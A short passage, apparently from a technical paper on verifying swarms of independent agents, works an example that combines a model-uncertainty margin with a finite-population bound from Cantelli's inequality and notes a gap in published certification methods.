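The two kinds of margin can be combined if agents are independent. Suppose 10,000 agents use p = 0.075 and the data show that q is at most 0.2. The calculated share in X peaks at 8.4% at step 2, 1.6 percentage points below the cap. The standard deviation is 0.28 points, so by Cantelli's inequality the swarm exceeds the cap at that step with probability at most 0.031. Published methods handle either a finite population or an unknown model. None appears to certify a distributional reach-avoid requirement under both.
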